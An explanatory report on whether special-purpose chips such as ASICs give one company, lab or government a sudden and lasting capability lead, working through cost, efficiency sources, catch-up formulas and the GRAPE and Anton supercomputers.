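# Do special-purpose chips produce sudden capability leads for one actor?

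## What a special-purpose chip is and what counts as a lead

A special-purpose chip is a computer chip designed for one task or a narrow family of tasks. Engineers call it an ASIC, short for application-specific integrated circuit. Most ASICs do everyday jobs, and the trade site TechTarget gives the chips in coffee makers, alarm clocks and network switches as examples. Others have powered very fast machines for simulating stars and proteins, playing chess, breaking codes, mining cryptocurrency and running artificial intelligence. General-purpose hardware means processors sold to many buyers for many uses.

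An ASIC can run the task it was designed for many times faster than a general-purpose processor can, largely because it spends no time or energy on anything else. So a company, laboratory or government that builds such a chip first might suddenly gain a large lead. Whether this has ever happened, and how long the lead lasted, depends a good deal on what counts as a lead.

### One task on four chips

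Suppose a computer has to brighten a photograph of a million pixels. Each pixel is a number, and the computer brightens it by adding 10.

A central processing unit (CPU), the main processor in a laptop or server, works through a list of instructions. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it into signals and executes it, a cycle that the newsletter Turing Post puts at billions of repetitions a second. So the CPU loads a pixel, adds 10, stores the result and moves on to the next. (Real CPUs can take a small batch of pixels at a time, which speeds things up without changing the principle.)

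A graphics processing unit (GPU) applies each instruction to thousands of pixels at once, which suits any job that splits into many identical pieces. The arithmetic inside AI models splits this way, and GPUs have become the standard hardware for AI.

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) holds a grid of small logic blocks with adjustable wiring between them. An engineer loads a configuration file that sets what each block does and which blocks connect. For the photograph, she would turn the blocks into a row of adders and stream the pixels through. The chip then needs no instructions, unlike a CPU or GPU, and *Practical Solutions in Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2023) attributes its energy efficiency to this difference. But a circuit made of adjustable blocks needs more components than a fixed one and runs slower. The FPGA programs in *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation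 with FPGAs* (2024) ran at about 600 million cycles a second, against more than 3 billion for a desktop Intel processor, so they had to do far more in each cycle to keep up.

An ASIC for the same job would have the same row of adders built in permanently, without the switches that make an FPGA adjustable. An ASIC is typically the smallest, fastest and most energy-efficient of the four, according to *ZynqNet* (2020), which describes an FPGA design.

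Now suppose the photographer wants the picture sharper instead of brighter. The owner of a CPU or GPU writes a new program, and the owner of an FPGA loads a new configuration, but the owner of the ASIC needs a new chip. *Evaluating Computing Platforms for Sustainability* (2026) makes this assumption about ASICs when it compares FPGAs with ASICs. Custom design also doesn't guarantee speed. *Democratizing Domain-Specific Computing* (2022) reports that a custom design can run from 108 times slower than a CPU to 89 times faster, depending on how well its designers optimise it.

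Most AI chips are more flexible than the photograph chip. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, unveiled its first ASIC, Jalapeño, in June 2026. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) describes it running several companies' language models and, as a joke, the video game Doom. GPUs now include circuits specifically for AI, and CSET's *AI Chips*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, classes them as AI chips alongside ASICs and FPGAs. For a question about leads, however, who buys a chip matters more than its circuitry. Nvidia, the dominant GPU maker, sells its GPUs to many competing buyers, so this report treats them as general-purpose hardware.

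### Training and inference

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training is the long computation that sets them. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model to produce an answer, and it happens every time someone asks a chatbot a question.

Training and inference strain hardware differently. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, explain that training needs the most total output from thousands of linked chips, whereas inference depends on the cost of each token (a word or piece of a word) and how long the user waits for it. A language model writes its answer one token at a time and has to read its parameters from memory again for each one, so a chip that does arithmetic very fast can still sit mostly idle, waiting for memory. An ASIC may lead by a wide margin at inference but offer little for training. OpenAI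 designed Jalapeño for inference.

Special-purpose chips matter for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, because computation is one of its most expensive inputs. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had an $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026, with most of it going to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. A developer whose chip did ten times as much training per dollar could attempt models that its rivals could not afford, and a government that monitored AI by counting Nvidia's GPUs might not anticipate them. Developers have more ordinary motives for designing chips. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) lists lower costs, rising demand and less dependence on Nvidia, while *Anthropic builds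 in-house chip design team* (Wang, 2026) describes that team as a response to a shortage of processors. Anthropic's 15 chip engineers also use Claude in their design work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discusses Claude's Role in Its Custom Chip Engineering* (2026). Such help could speed up both a developer's first chip and a rival's response to it.

### From design to deployment

Engineers begin a new chip by writing a description, in a specialised programming language, of what its circuits should do and how data should move among them. They then simulate the design to find errors, a stage called verification. They do this carefully because nobody can rewire a chip after manufacture. Larger designs take longer to simulate and need more test cases, but how steeply the cost of verification rises is debatable. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost* rejects the common claim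 that it grows with the square of a design's size. Once the engineers have turned the description into a physical layout, they send the finished design off for manufacture, a step called tape-out.

The factory usually belongs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. The best known is TSMC in Taiwan. TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag* estimates that one factory for 2-nanometre chips, a very advanced generation, costs about $28 billion. Hardly any designer therefore owns one, and competitors often depend on the same foundry. A typical tape-out costs tens of millions of dollars and takes roughly six months to produce a finished chip, which may not work, according to a Reuters report in Republic World (2025). If the chip fails, the engineers correct the design, pay for new masks (the stencils that print the circuits) and try again.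 Intel's Ice Lake server processor went through many such rounds. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* (2022), Intel was preparing the first masks in early 2018, launched the processor in April 2021 and reached large volumes only in the second half of that year.

Jalapeño's development was about as fast as the process gets. OpenAI (2026) counts nine months from initial design to tape-out and believes that no high-performance ASIC has been developed faster. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months, from the hiring of the team in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025. The team then had to wait for the chip to come back from TSMC, test it, and write software for it from scratch. OpenAI planned to begin deployment by the end of 2026. Shan and colleagues expect most of the output only at the end of 2027, more than three years after the team was hired.

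Chip developers also spend the money early. Designing an advanced AI chip costs roughly half a billion dollars, according to industry sources in The Star's *Exclusive-Anthropic weighs building it own AI chips, sources say* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* reports that the consulting firm IBS put the cost of a fairly large 2-nanometre design at $725 million, including about $314 million for software and about $154 million for verification. That sum probably covers a whole family of chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers*.

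On either figure, the designer pays up front, so the cost per chip depends on how many are made. Half a billion dollars spread over 10,000 chips is $50,000 each, more than the $30,000 to $40,000 that Patel and Singh give as the price of Nvidia's B200 GPU. Spread over a million chips, it is $500 each. An actor with a small market therefore needs a reason other than commercial return to pay for a design. In *Arch2030*, Ceze, Hill and Wenisch (2016) credited specialised hardware with energy savings of up to 10,000-fold per operation, but found that it had succeeded commercially only in enormous markets such as video games.

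### Four tests

A chip has produced a sudden capability lead for one actor only if the gain was large, sudden compared with the earlier trend, and held by that actor alone. The chip must also have given the actor a useful capability, not only faster arithmetic.

Ordinary hardware also improves, so whether a chip's gain is sudden depends on how long ordinary progress would have taken to match it. If performance on a task had been doubling every *T* years, a chip that multiplies it by *G* delivers *T* × log₂(*G*) years of progress at once. With a doubling every two years, an eightfold gain equals six years of progress. A discontinuity is a jump equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate. CSET calculates that an AI chip a thousand times as efficient as a CPU represents 26 years of CPU improvement, which implies a doubling about every 2.6 years. But that calculation uses the CPU as its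 baseline. If GPUs were already 500 times as efficient as a CPU at the task, the new chip would only double the efficiency already available to buyers, which would represent a couple of years of progress at most.

The size of a lead is how many times better the leader does than the next-best actor on a stated measure. People often quote the leader's improvement over its own previous equipment instead. A firm whose new chip is a hundred times faster than its old one has no lead if a competitor's chip is just as fast.

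An actor can be the sole owner of a chip while others have chips that perform just as well. Cherney (2026) reports in *OpenAI unveils custom chip it designed with Broadcom* that only OpenAI will use Jalapeño. In the same report, Hock Tan, the chief executive of Broadcom, which helped design the chip, says it is as good as Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs or Google's own AI chips. If he is right, Jalapeño does not give OpenAI a capability that others lack.

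A case passes the last test only if the extra speed let the leader do something that mattered and that others could not do in time or could not afford. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s Jalapeño Benchmark Promises Faster, Cheaper AI* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI began offering its model GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 14 times the standard speed on hardware from the chip company Cerebras. Customers get answers sooner, which is worth paying for, but the model is no smarter. Sometimes speed alone does make a result useful. For example, a forecast of tomorrow's weather is worthless if it takes thirty hours to compute and valuable if it takes three.

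### How the measure changes the answer

Lead duration is the time from the leader's first working use until another actor matches the level the leader reached in that first use, on the same measure. If the leader has since moved further ahead, that is a new lead and is timed separately. An announcement or a laboratory demonstration does not count as working use.

The size and duration of a lead can vary widely depending on how they are measured, even for a single chip. Suppose two laboratories simulate how candidate drugs bind to a protein. One has built an ASIC that completes 100 simulations a day, draws 1,000 watts and costs $50,000, including its share of the design cost. The other buys GPUs that each complete 10 simulations a day, draw 500 watts and cost $10,000. The GPU laboratory has found a better method, which needs 50 simulations instead of 100 to determine whether a drug binds.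 The ASIC cannot run this method because the old one is built into its circuits. Each laboratory has $5 million to spend on chips, which buys 100 ASICs or 500 GPUs.

Suppose also that GPUs double in speed every two years at the same price and power, and that the method doesn't change. The GPU laboratory then catches up in 2 × log₂(lead) years.

| Measure | ASIC laboratory | GPU laboratory | Lead size | Lead duration |
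|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw speed (simulations a day per chip) | 100 | 10 | 10× | 6.6 years |
| Performance per watt (simulations a day per kilowatt) | 100 | 20 | 5× | 4.6 years |
| Price-performance (simulations a day per $1,000) | 2 | 1 | 2× | 2 years |
| Results achieved (drugs settled a day for $5 million) | 100 | 100 | none | none |

The first row is the one that would appear in a press release. The second would matter to a laboratory short of electricity, the third to a laboratory short of money, and the last to patients.

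Real chips show the same spread. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compares the company's chip with Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300 on one model, DeepSeek R1, and reports leads ranging from 1.7 to 104 times. At peak output, Jalapeño did 1.7 times as much work per unit of rated power. It finished a whole request 3.6 times faster, and at its quickest it produced tokens for a single user 4.1 times faster. The lead reaches 104 times when both systems are held to the fastest token rate the Nvidia system could manage. At that rate, the Nvidia hardware can serve very few users at once and its total output falls sharply, while Jalapeño can still run faster.

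The result also depends on which chip Jalapeño is compared with. Shan and colleagues, who watched the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, thought the comparison with Blackwell was unfair, because Nvidia's newer Rubin systems use the same generation of memory as Jalapeño and were already starting to ship while OpenAI had only engineering samples. Jalapeño still produced more output per unit of power than Rubin. The two were almost equal in output per dollar, although the Rubin figures included speculative decoding, a software shortcut that OpenAI had not yet added to its own chip.

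## Where the speed-up comes from and how fast it wears away

All the electrical power a chip draws turns into heat, and a cooling system can remove only so much of it. The energy each operation needs therefore limits how many operations the chip can do per second. A 500-watt chip that needs 140 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation can do about 3.6 trillion operations per second. At 1 picojoule per operation, it could do 500 trillion.

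Engineers modelled four general-purpose processors compressing high-definition video and found that they used about 500 times as much energy per frame as an ASIC doing the same job. Each instruction took about 140 picojoules, but the arithmetic itself, mostly on small whole numbers, needed less than 1 picojoule. The engineers then converted the processors step by step into something close to the ASIC and measured how much energy each change saved.

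### Where the savings are

An ASIC saves energy by not fetching and decoding instructions, but this explains only a small part of its advantage. Eliminating all the energy used to fetch instructions would have made the video system less than a third more efficient, because control circuits and moving data in and out of storage also use energy. Making each instruction perform 8 to 18 operations instead of one helped much more, cutting energy use about tenfold. The engineers then added purpose-built circuits, including one that makes 256 pixel comparisons in a single step, which brought the system's energy use to within three times that of the ASIC.

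Leaving things out also frees space on the chip. According to *KHARMA* (Prather, 2024), a paper about software for simulating black holes, designers who specialise a processor remove features such as branch prediction, the circuitry that guesses which instruction will come next. They fill the space with more arithmetic units.

Using numbers with fewer digits also saves energy. A computer multiplies much as people do on paper, multiplying each digit of one number by each digit of the other. Two 32-digit binary numbers need 1,024 of these small products, while two 8-digit ones need 64, so an 8-bit multiplier can be roughly a sixteenth of the size. Many AI models lose little accuracy when their numbers are rounded this way, though a bank could not round its accounts like this. Google's first AI chip worked with 8-bit whole numbers.

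Using many slow units instead of one fast unit is another large saving. Muralidhar, Borovica-Gajic and Buyya (2020), in *Energy Efficient Computing Systems*, give the standard formula for the power that a circuit draws when it switches:

*P* = *A* × *C* × *V*² × *f*

Here *A* is how often the wires change state, *C* is their capacitance (roughly, how much charge it takes to change them), *V* is the voltage and *f* is the clock speed. A faster clock usually needs a higher voltage, so power grows roughly with the cube of clock speed. In the ideal case, two units at half speed do the work of one at full speed using a quarter of the power. Real circuits save less because they leak power even when idle and stop working if the voltage falls too low.

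*The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) compares an Intel server CPU with an Nvidia P100 GPU. The CPU does 28 calculations at once at around 3 billion cycles a second, and the GPU does 3,584 at 1.1 billion, so the GPU can do 40 to 54 times as many calculations a second. But the speed-ups on Nvidia's own list of programs that suit GPUs range from 5 times for a plasma simulation to just over 35 times for an image-recognition network. The GPU can move only about ten times as much data to and from memory as the CPU, which probably explains part of the shortfall.

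Moving data often uses the most energy. According to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), an operation on 16-bit numbers takes about 0.15 picojoules. Sending one bit across a chip takes 0.6, and reading one bit from the main memory, which sits on separate chips, takes about 5. Reading a 16-bit number therefore takes about 80 picojoules, more than 500 times as much as doing arithmetic with it. Better arithmetic circuits save almost no energy if the chip uses the number once and discards it. Keeping the number close by and using it a thousand times reduces the energy spent on reading it to about 0.08 picojoules per use.

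*Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System* (2016) concludes that large gains are possible only when the main memory is idle most of the time. Few programs allow this. According to Thompson and Spanuth, a task suits a special-purpose chip if it splits into many parallel pieces, follows a stable and regular pattern, needs few trips to memory and tolerates low precision. Video compression does well on all four criteria, while a web browser does badly on most of them.

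### Amdahl's law

Even a task that suits a special-purpose chip usually has some parts that don't. Amdahl's law, which bears the name of the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the overall speed-up when a chip makes a fraction *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

The last stage of the video system packs the results into a stream of bits, each depending on the ones before, so extra parallel units hardly help. This stage took only 1.6% of the running time. If a chip sped up the other 98.4% by a factor of 500, the whole job would speed up by a factor of 1 / (0.016 + 0.984/500), or about 56. Even if the other stages took no time at all, the factor would be only 62.5. To make the whole job 500 times faster, a designer would have to redesign the last stage as well.

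The same law limits what faster arithmetic can do for AI. *Defying Moore* estimates what would happen if a manufacturer rebuilt a 12-nanometre AI chip with 3-nanometre transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. The arithmetic would run 14.5 times faster. But for a language model, arithmetic accounts for only 64% of the running time. Another 26% goes on moving data to and from memory, which would not speed up, and the last 10% consists of small operations that would run perhaps two or three times faster. The model would therefore run about 2.9 times faster. Judging how much faster a new chip will run a language model requires knowing its memory speed as well as its arithmetic speed.

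### The accelerator wall

Designers can repeat some of these savings, but they can remove the instruction circuits only once. Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The accelerator wall*, argue that special-purpose chips owe much of their continuing improvement to better transistors, and that gains from design itself eventually reach a limit, which they call the accelerator wall.

To show this, they had to separate design from manufacturing, which usually improve together. They collected datasheets for 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs and built a model of what a chip can physically do, given its generation of transistors, its area, its clock speed and its power budget. They then took a series of special-purpose chips and divided each one's measured improvement by the improvement that the physical model predicted. They credited the remainder to everything above the transistors, including circuit design,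 software and algorithms:

design gain = total gain / gain expected from better transistors

Bitcoin mining is the starkest example of a speed-up that came mostly from better transistors rather than better chip design. Miners compete to solve a puzzle by repeatedly running one fixed function, SHA-256, with different inputs. Between late 2012 and 2016, mining ASICs became 510 times faster per unit of chip area. Better transistors accounted for a factor of 307, and better design for the remaining factor of about 1.7. The gain from design did not grow in the last two years of the data.

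Other mature tasks look similar. Among video-decoding ASICs, the fastest handled 64 times as many pixels a second as the slowest, yet the best performers made slightly worse use of their transistors than the first chip in the series. GPUs drew game graphics up to 16 times faster over several generations, with a design gain of between 1.0 and 1.6. For image-recognition networks on FPGAs, however, Fuchs and Wentzlaff found design gains of up to sixfold within a few years. They attributed these gains to the youth of the field, in which researchers were still finding better ways to do the calculation.

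The blog of SIGARCH, a society of computer architects, describes two ways that progress in special-purpose chips can stall. A task like Bitcoin mining needs such simple, fixed hardware that a reasonable first design leaves little to improve. A task like drawing graphics can always use more parallel units, but those need more transistors, so improvement stops when chips can't fit any more.

A lead from a special-purpose chip is hard to keep because the large design gain arrives with the first good ASIC, and most of the later progress comes from factories that also serve competitors. By Fuchs and Wentzlaff's figures, a 2012 Bitcoin mining chip remade with 2016 transistors, using the same design, would have outperformed the original by about 300 times.

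Their forecasts have held up less well than their method. They assumed 5-nanometre transistors would be the last generation and projected, for example, that Bitcoin ASICs could become at most 2 to 20 times faster. Foundries have since moved on to 2 nanometres. *Defying Moore* also objects that the study offers little evidence about modern AI, where design may have more room to improve. It describes a 12-nanometre AI chip called Galileo that, in simulation, trains models 2.2 times as fast as Nvidia's 7-nanometre A100 and 1.1 times as fast as the 5-nanometre H100. Nobody has built Galileo, and real chips tend to have more problems than simulated ones. Still, the result suggests that in 2019 it was too early to conclude that design gains in AI were exhausted.

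### How long ordinary hardware takes to catch up

Suppose a new chip is *S* times as fast as the best general-purpose hardware, which improves by a fraction *g* every year. After *t* years the general-purpose hardware is (1 + *g*)^*t* times as fast as it was at the start. It catches up when this equals *S*, so the lead lasts

*t* = ln *S* / ln(1 + *g*)

The calculation for the two drug laboratories in the previous section was the same, with *g* at 41%, which doubles speed every two years. A hundredfold lead lasts about 12 years if *g* is 48% a year and about 48 years if it is 10%. A 1.9-fold lead lasts about 2.2 years at 34%. How long a lead lasts depends on the logarithm of its size, so a hundredfold lead lasts only twice as long as a tenfold one.

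How long a fixed lead lasts then depends on *g*, for which there are several estimates. Thompson and Spanuth take theirs from US Bureau of Labor Statistics data on CPU performance per dollar. Prather fits curves to the speed of CPUs and GPUs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) tracks the ten fastest AI supercomputers of each period. The columns headed 2×, 10× and 100× give the years until a fixed lead of that size disappears.

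| What improves | Yearly growth | 2× lead | 10× lead | 100× lead | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU performance per dollar, 2000–04 | 48% | 1.8 | 5.9 | 12 | Thompson and Spanuth |
| CPU performance per dollar, 2004–08 | 29% | 2.7 | 9.0 | 18 | Thompson and Spanuth |
| CPU performance per dollar, 2008–13 | 8% | 9.0 | 30 | 60 | Thompson and Spanuth |
| CPU speed, all cores, 2006–23 | 32% | 2.5 | 8.3 | 17 | Prather |
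| GPU speed, 2006–23 | 40% | 2.0 | 6.8 | 14 | Prather |
| AI supercomputers, performance per watt, 2019–25 | 34% | 2.4 | 7.9 | 16 | Pilz and colleagues |
| AI supercomputers, total performance, 2019–25 | 150% | 0.8 | 2.5 | 5 | Pilz and colleagues |

The 34% figure is often useful for AI chips, but only for a lead in performance per watt, which is what it measures. Pilz and colleagues report that total performance grew by a factor of 2.5 a year and hardware cost by a factor of 1.9, which implies that performance per dollar grew about 32% a year.

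The 60-year figure is not credible because it assumes that the rival will keep buying CPUs for six decades and that CPUs will keep improving at the slow pace of 2008–13. The rival would switch to GPUs if the task suited them, as many scientific laboratories did. CPUs also look less stagnant on other measures, since Prather's score for whole CPUs rose four times as fast as the Bureau's figure for performance per dollar.

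The bottom row of the table matters more for AI. A rival who cannot buy better chips can often buy more of them. The number of chips in the leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, and so did the performance of each chip. Together, these growth rates would erase a tenfold lead in total computing power in two and a half years, although the rival's hardware bill would nearly double every year. Catching up this way works only for tasks that can be split across many machines. A chess program with three minutes to choose a move, for example, gains much less from extra processors.

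The formula also holds the leader's chip fixed, as the definition of lead duration requires. If the leader's chips improve at a yearly rate *h*, the rival catches up with the leader's newest chip only after ln *S* / (ln(1 + *g*) − ln(1 + *h*)) years, and never if *h* is at least as large as *g*. But the leader must design and tape out a new chip for each improvement, while the rival can buy the next GPU.

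Hardware also doesn't improve smoothly. Pilz and colleagues find that efficiency jumps whenever a new AI chip comes out, so a lead calculated at 2.2 years using the formula may end after one year or last for three. A rival ASIC or better software can also end it much sooner, regardless of progress in ordinary hardware.

A special-purpose chip loses part of its lead before it enters use. Engineers might set out to design a chip five times as efficient as the GPUs of that day and take three years to get it into use. With GPU efficiency improving at 34% a year, GPUs become 2.4 times as efficient in that time. The new chip is then only 2.1 times as efficient as the latest GPUs, which catch up in about another two and a half years.

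### When a custom chip repays its cost

A short lead may still be worth having if the chip is cheap enough. Thompson and Spanuth ask how many chips a buyer must order before a custom design beats a series of general-purpose ones. A custom chip costs more, because a small number of chips must cover the whole cost of the design. For the price of one, the buyer could instead purchase a general-purpose chip now, a better one in four years, and so on. Let *T* be the number of years that this series would last. The custom chip breaks even when its speed advantage equals the average speed of the series over those years, with today's general-purpose chip as 1:

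speed advantage = (e^(*rT*) − 1) / (*rT*), where *r* = ln(1 + *g*)

The value of *T* depends on the size of the order. If *m* is the number of years a buyer keeps each general-purpose chip, *F* the fixed cost of the custom design, *k* the cost of making one chip and *N* the number ordered, then

*T* = (*m*/2) × (1 + *F*/(*kN*))

The 2 appears because Thompson and Spanuth assume that half of a general-purpose chip's cost is its share of design and other fixed costs. They set *m* at 4 years, *F* at $30 million and *k* at $50, and arrive at these minimum orders:

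| Speed advantage | Chips needed at 48% a year | Chips needed at 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100× | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10× | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2× | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

When CPUs were improving quickly, a buyer who needed about 83,000 chips needed a hundredfold speed-up to justify a custom design. Once progress slowed to 8%, a twofold speed-up was enough. This helps explain why special-purpose chips were rare in the 1990s and became common later. Having to rewrite software also raises the speed-up needed, because it adds to the fixed cost. At Thompson and Spanuth's estimate of $11 a line, rewriting a program of 100,000 lines adds about $1 million, and rewriting one the size of Microsoft Office adds about $500 million.

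The model describes a patient buyer, sometimes an absurdly patient one. At 8% growth and an order of 15,000 chips, *T* is 82 years. Someone who wants a capability lead is usually in a hurry and, if the work splits across many chips, can simply compare speed per dollar. On the same assumptions, custom chips cost about $411 each in an order of 83,000, against $100 for a general-purpose chip. For the same money, the custom chips give more computation over the next four years if they are more than 4.1 times as fast, not 100 times. A government or rich company that cares mainly about the next few years could therefore sensibly order a chip that would be a poor investment over a longer period.

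The dollar amounts are also old. An advanced AI chip now costs around half a billion dollars to design (see the previous section), but each copy costs far more than $50 to make. The formula depends only on the ratio of *F* to *k*. If a copy cost $5,000 to make, the ratio would be 100,000 instead of Thompson and Spanuth's 600,000, and all the minimum orders would be a sixth as large.

### The hardware lottery

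The break-even model assumes that the buyer will still want to do the same calculation years later. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) reports that a chip is worth developing only if it will be used for more than three years, and that a new one typically takes two to three years to develop. The designer is therefore betting on what people will want to compute five or six years from now.

Hooker's hardware lottery is the tendency of research ideas to succeed because they suit the available hardware and software, whether or not they are better than the alternatives. Neural networks, the basis of today's AI, lost this lottery for decades. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but CPUs were poor at the large matrix multiplications involved. Researchers later found that GPUs, developed for graphics, did these well. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores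 to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

Special-purpose chips can also hold back models that don't suit them. Capsule networks, for example, are image-recognition models designed to cope better with rotated objects. They run reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and Google's AI chips, because they rely on operations other than the matrix multiplications those chips do best. Capsule networks may never have amounted to much, but few people will find out because testing them at scale costs so much more than testing an ordinary network.

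An actor with a special-purpose chip is especially exposed to this risk. If its chip has a hundredfold lead over general-purpose hardware that improves by 34% a year, the lead should last almost 16 years. But if researchers also find methods that cut the computation needed by a third every year, and these methods run on GPUs but not on the chip, the lead lasts less than seven years.

Designers can reduce the risk by sticking to operations that nearly every method needs. Hooker considers matrix multiplication a safe choice for AI because so many commercial systems depend on it. But Nvidia also builds matrix-multiplication circuits into its GPUs, so a chip specialized for that operation has less room to be faster than the hardware everyone else can buy.

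## Custom supercomputers for astronomy and biology against ordinary hardware

Astronomers in Tokyo and a private laboratory in New York both built supercomputers around chips that calculate the forces between particles. The Tokyo machines, called GRAPE, simulate stars pulling on one another, and an ordinary graphics card (GPU) caught up with them in 2007. The New York machines, called Anton, simulate the motion of proteins. Anton 1 began work in 2008, and in 2020 a GPU working on a smaller problem still ran at about a seventh of its speed.

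In both kinds of simulation, the computer adds up the forces on every particle, moves each particle a tiny distance and starts again. Calculating the forces takes nearly all the time. A direct simulation of a cluster of 100,000 stars calculates the pull between the stars in each of about 5 billion pairs.

### Gravity in hardware

The first special-purpose computer for simulating gravity used light bulbs instead of chips. In 1941 the Swedish astronomer Erik Holmberg represented two colliding galaxies with 37 bulbs each. Light weakens with the square of distance, as gravity does, so he could find the pull at any point by measuring the brightness there. Digital computers could not run a simulation of similar size until almost 20 years later, according to *A pilgrimage to gravity on GPUs* (Bédorf and Portegies Zwart, 2012).

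GRAPE, short for GRAvity PipE, came from a small group of astrophysicists at the University of Tokyo, whose first machine dates from 1989. They did not try to build a whole computer. Fukushige, Hut and Makino, in *High-Performance Special-Purpose Computers in Science*, compare GRAPE to a graphics card: an ordinary workstation, the host, runs almost all of the program and calls on GRAPE only for the innermost loop. The host sends the stars' masses and positions, and GRAPE returns the acceleration of each star *i*:

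acceleration of *i* = sum over all other stars *j* of *G* × *m*ⱼ × (*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ) / |*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ|³

Here *G* is the gravitational constant, *m* is mass and *x* is position. The chip computes this formula with a pipeline, a row of circuits that each handle one step. The first circuit subtracts the positions, the next ones work out the distance, and later ones multiply by the mass and add the result to a running total. New pairs of stars enter while earlier pairs are still being processed.

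Almost all of GRAPE's transistors therefore do arithmetic. Fukushige and colleagues also give a less technical reason for their success. A small university group is unlikely to design a better programmable computer than a large company can, but large companies don't design chips for a single formula, so "there is essentially no competition".

GRAPE-1 performed about as well as a Cray X-MP supercomputer at a ten-thousandth of the cost, according to Yokota and Barba (2011), in *Hierarchical N-body simulations with auto-tuning for heterogeneous systems*, though the Cray could also run other programs. *The Formation of Galaxies* found that a workstation with a later GRAPE board was also about as fast as a Cray, but only on problems dominated by gravity. In simulations that included gas, the speed of the host workstation mattered a great deal, as Amdahl's law would predict.

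### A short lead in speed and a long one in price

GRAPE-4, finished in 1995 for about $2 million, had a peak speed of 1.08 teraflops (trillion calculations a second). Yokota and Barba call it the first computer to reach one teraflop. It never appeared in the Top500 ranking of supercomputers because it could not run the ranking's linear algebra test. The first general-purpose machine of similar speed was ASCI Red, which had about 9,000 processors, cost around $50 million and was completed in late 1997. GRAPE-4's lead in raw speed therefore lasted about two years.

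GRAPE-4's lead in price-performance lasted much longer. ASCI Red came two years later and still cost 25 times as much for about the same peak speed. At the rates of improvement that Thompson and Spanuth give for CPUs, ordinary hardware would have offered GRAPE-4's speed at the same price in about 2007, some twelve years after GRAPE-4 was ready. This rough estimate overstates GRAPE-4's lead, because the machine reached only part of its peak speed in practice. In one prize-winning simulation of two black holes, a sixth of the machine sustained 112 billion calculations a second, about 60% of that portion's peak. In another, of dark matter gathering around a galaxy, three-quarters of the machine reached about 40% of its peak.

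The Tokyo group did little to keep this advantage to itself. By the late 1990s, astronomers in many countries were using more than 40 small GRAPE-3 and GRAPE-4 machines. *Direct Simulation of Dense Stellar Systems with GRAPE-6* set out a plan to sell small versions of the next model, and argued that this was essential to getting the most science out of the hardware. GRAPE put its users ahead of other astronomers, but no single group held the capability alone for long.

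### How a games card caught up

GRAPE-6 used the same idea as GRAPE-4. *GRAPE-6*, by Makino, Fukushige and colleagues, describes a chip with six pipelines instead of one and a clock of 90 megahertz instead of 32, with 2,048 chips in the full machine. GRAPE-4's pipeline had also needed three clock cycles for each pair of stars. Together these changes make GRAPE-6 about 60 times as fast as GRAPE-4. The group later put a few of the chips on a single card for a desktop computer, and *GRAPE-6A*, by Fukushige and Makino, gives the card's peak speed as 130 billion calculations a second.

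In February 2007, *High Performance Direct Gravitational N-body Simulations on Graphics Processing Units*, by Portegies Zwart and Belleman, compared a version of the GRAPE card with Nvidia's GeForce 8800GTX, a GPU for computer games. They programmed the GPU in Cg, a language for visual effects. It was a few times slower than the GRAPE card and about ten times less accurate, but it was cheap, and its memory could hold 9 million stars, compared with at most 256,000 on the GRAPE card.

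Nvidia then released CUDA, a language for using GPUs for work other than graphics. The second part of the same work (July 2007) used CUDA on the same model of GPU, and within five months the better software had made the GPU about as fast as the GRAPE card for simulations of 100,000 stars or more. GRAPE kept an advantage in the most exacting simulations, which use very small time steps and no softening. Softening is an approximation that weakens gravity at very short distances so that near-collisions don't produce enormous forces. The GRAPE chip design was about six years old by then, since the group had planned to complete GRAPE-6 by 2001.

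The group's next chip, GRAPE-DR, was programmable, much like a GPU. Bédorf and Portegies Zwart estimate that it was about twice as fast as a GPU for direct simulations when it came out in 2007, a lead of about two years at the rate GPUs were improving. By then, competitive chips had become too expensive for a university group to manufacture, while sales to computer gamers were funding Nvidia's chips.

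GRAPE's popularity also made it easy to abandon. Most serious star-cluster programs already sent their force calculations to a GRAPE card. In 2009 researchers released Sapporo, a software library that accepted GRAPE's commands and ran them on a GPU, so astronomers could switch without rewriting their programs.

### Anton and the millisecond

Anton is a supercomputer at D. E. Shaw Research, the laboratory of David Shaw, a computer scientist who made his fortune with a hedge fund. Anton simulates molecular dynamics, the motion of every atom in a protein and the water around it. Atoms vibrate so fast that each step of the simulation can cover only about 2.5 femtoseconds (quadrillionths of a second). Proteins often take microseconds or milliseconds to fold into shape or open a gap where a drug could fit, and simulating one millisecond takes about 400 billion steps.

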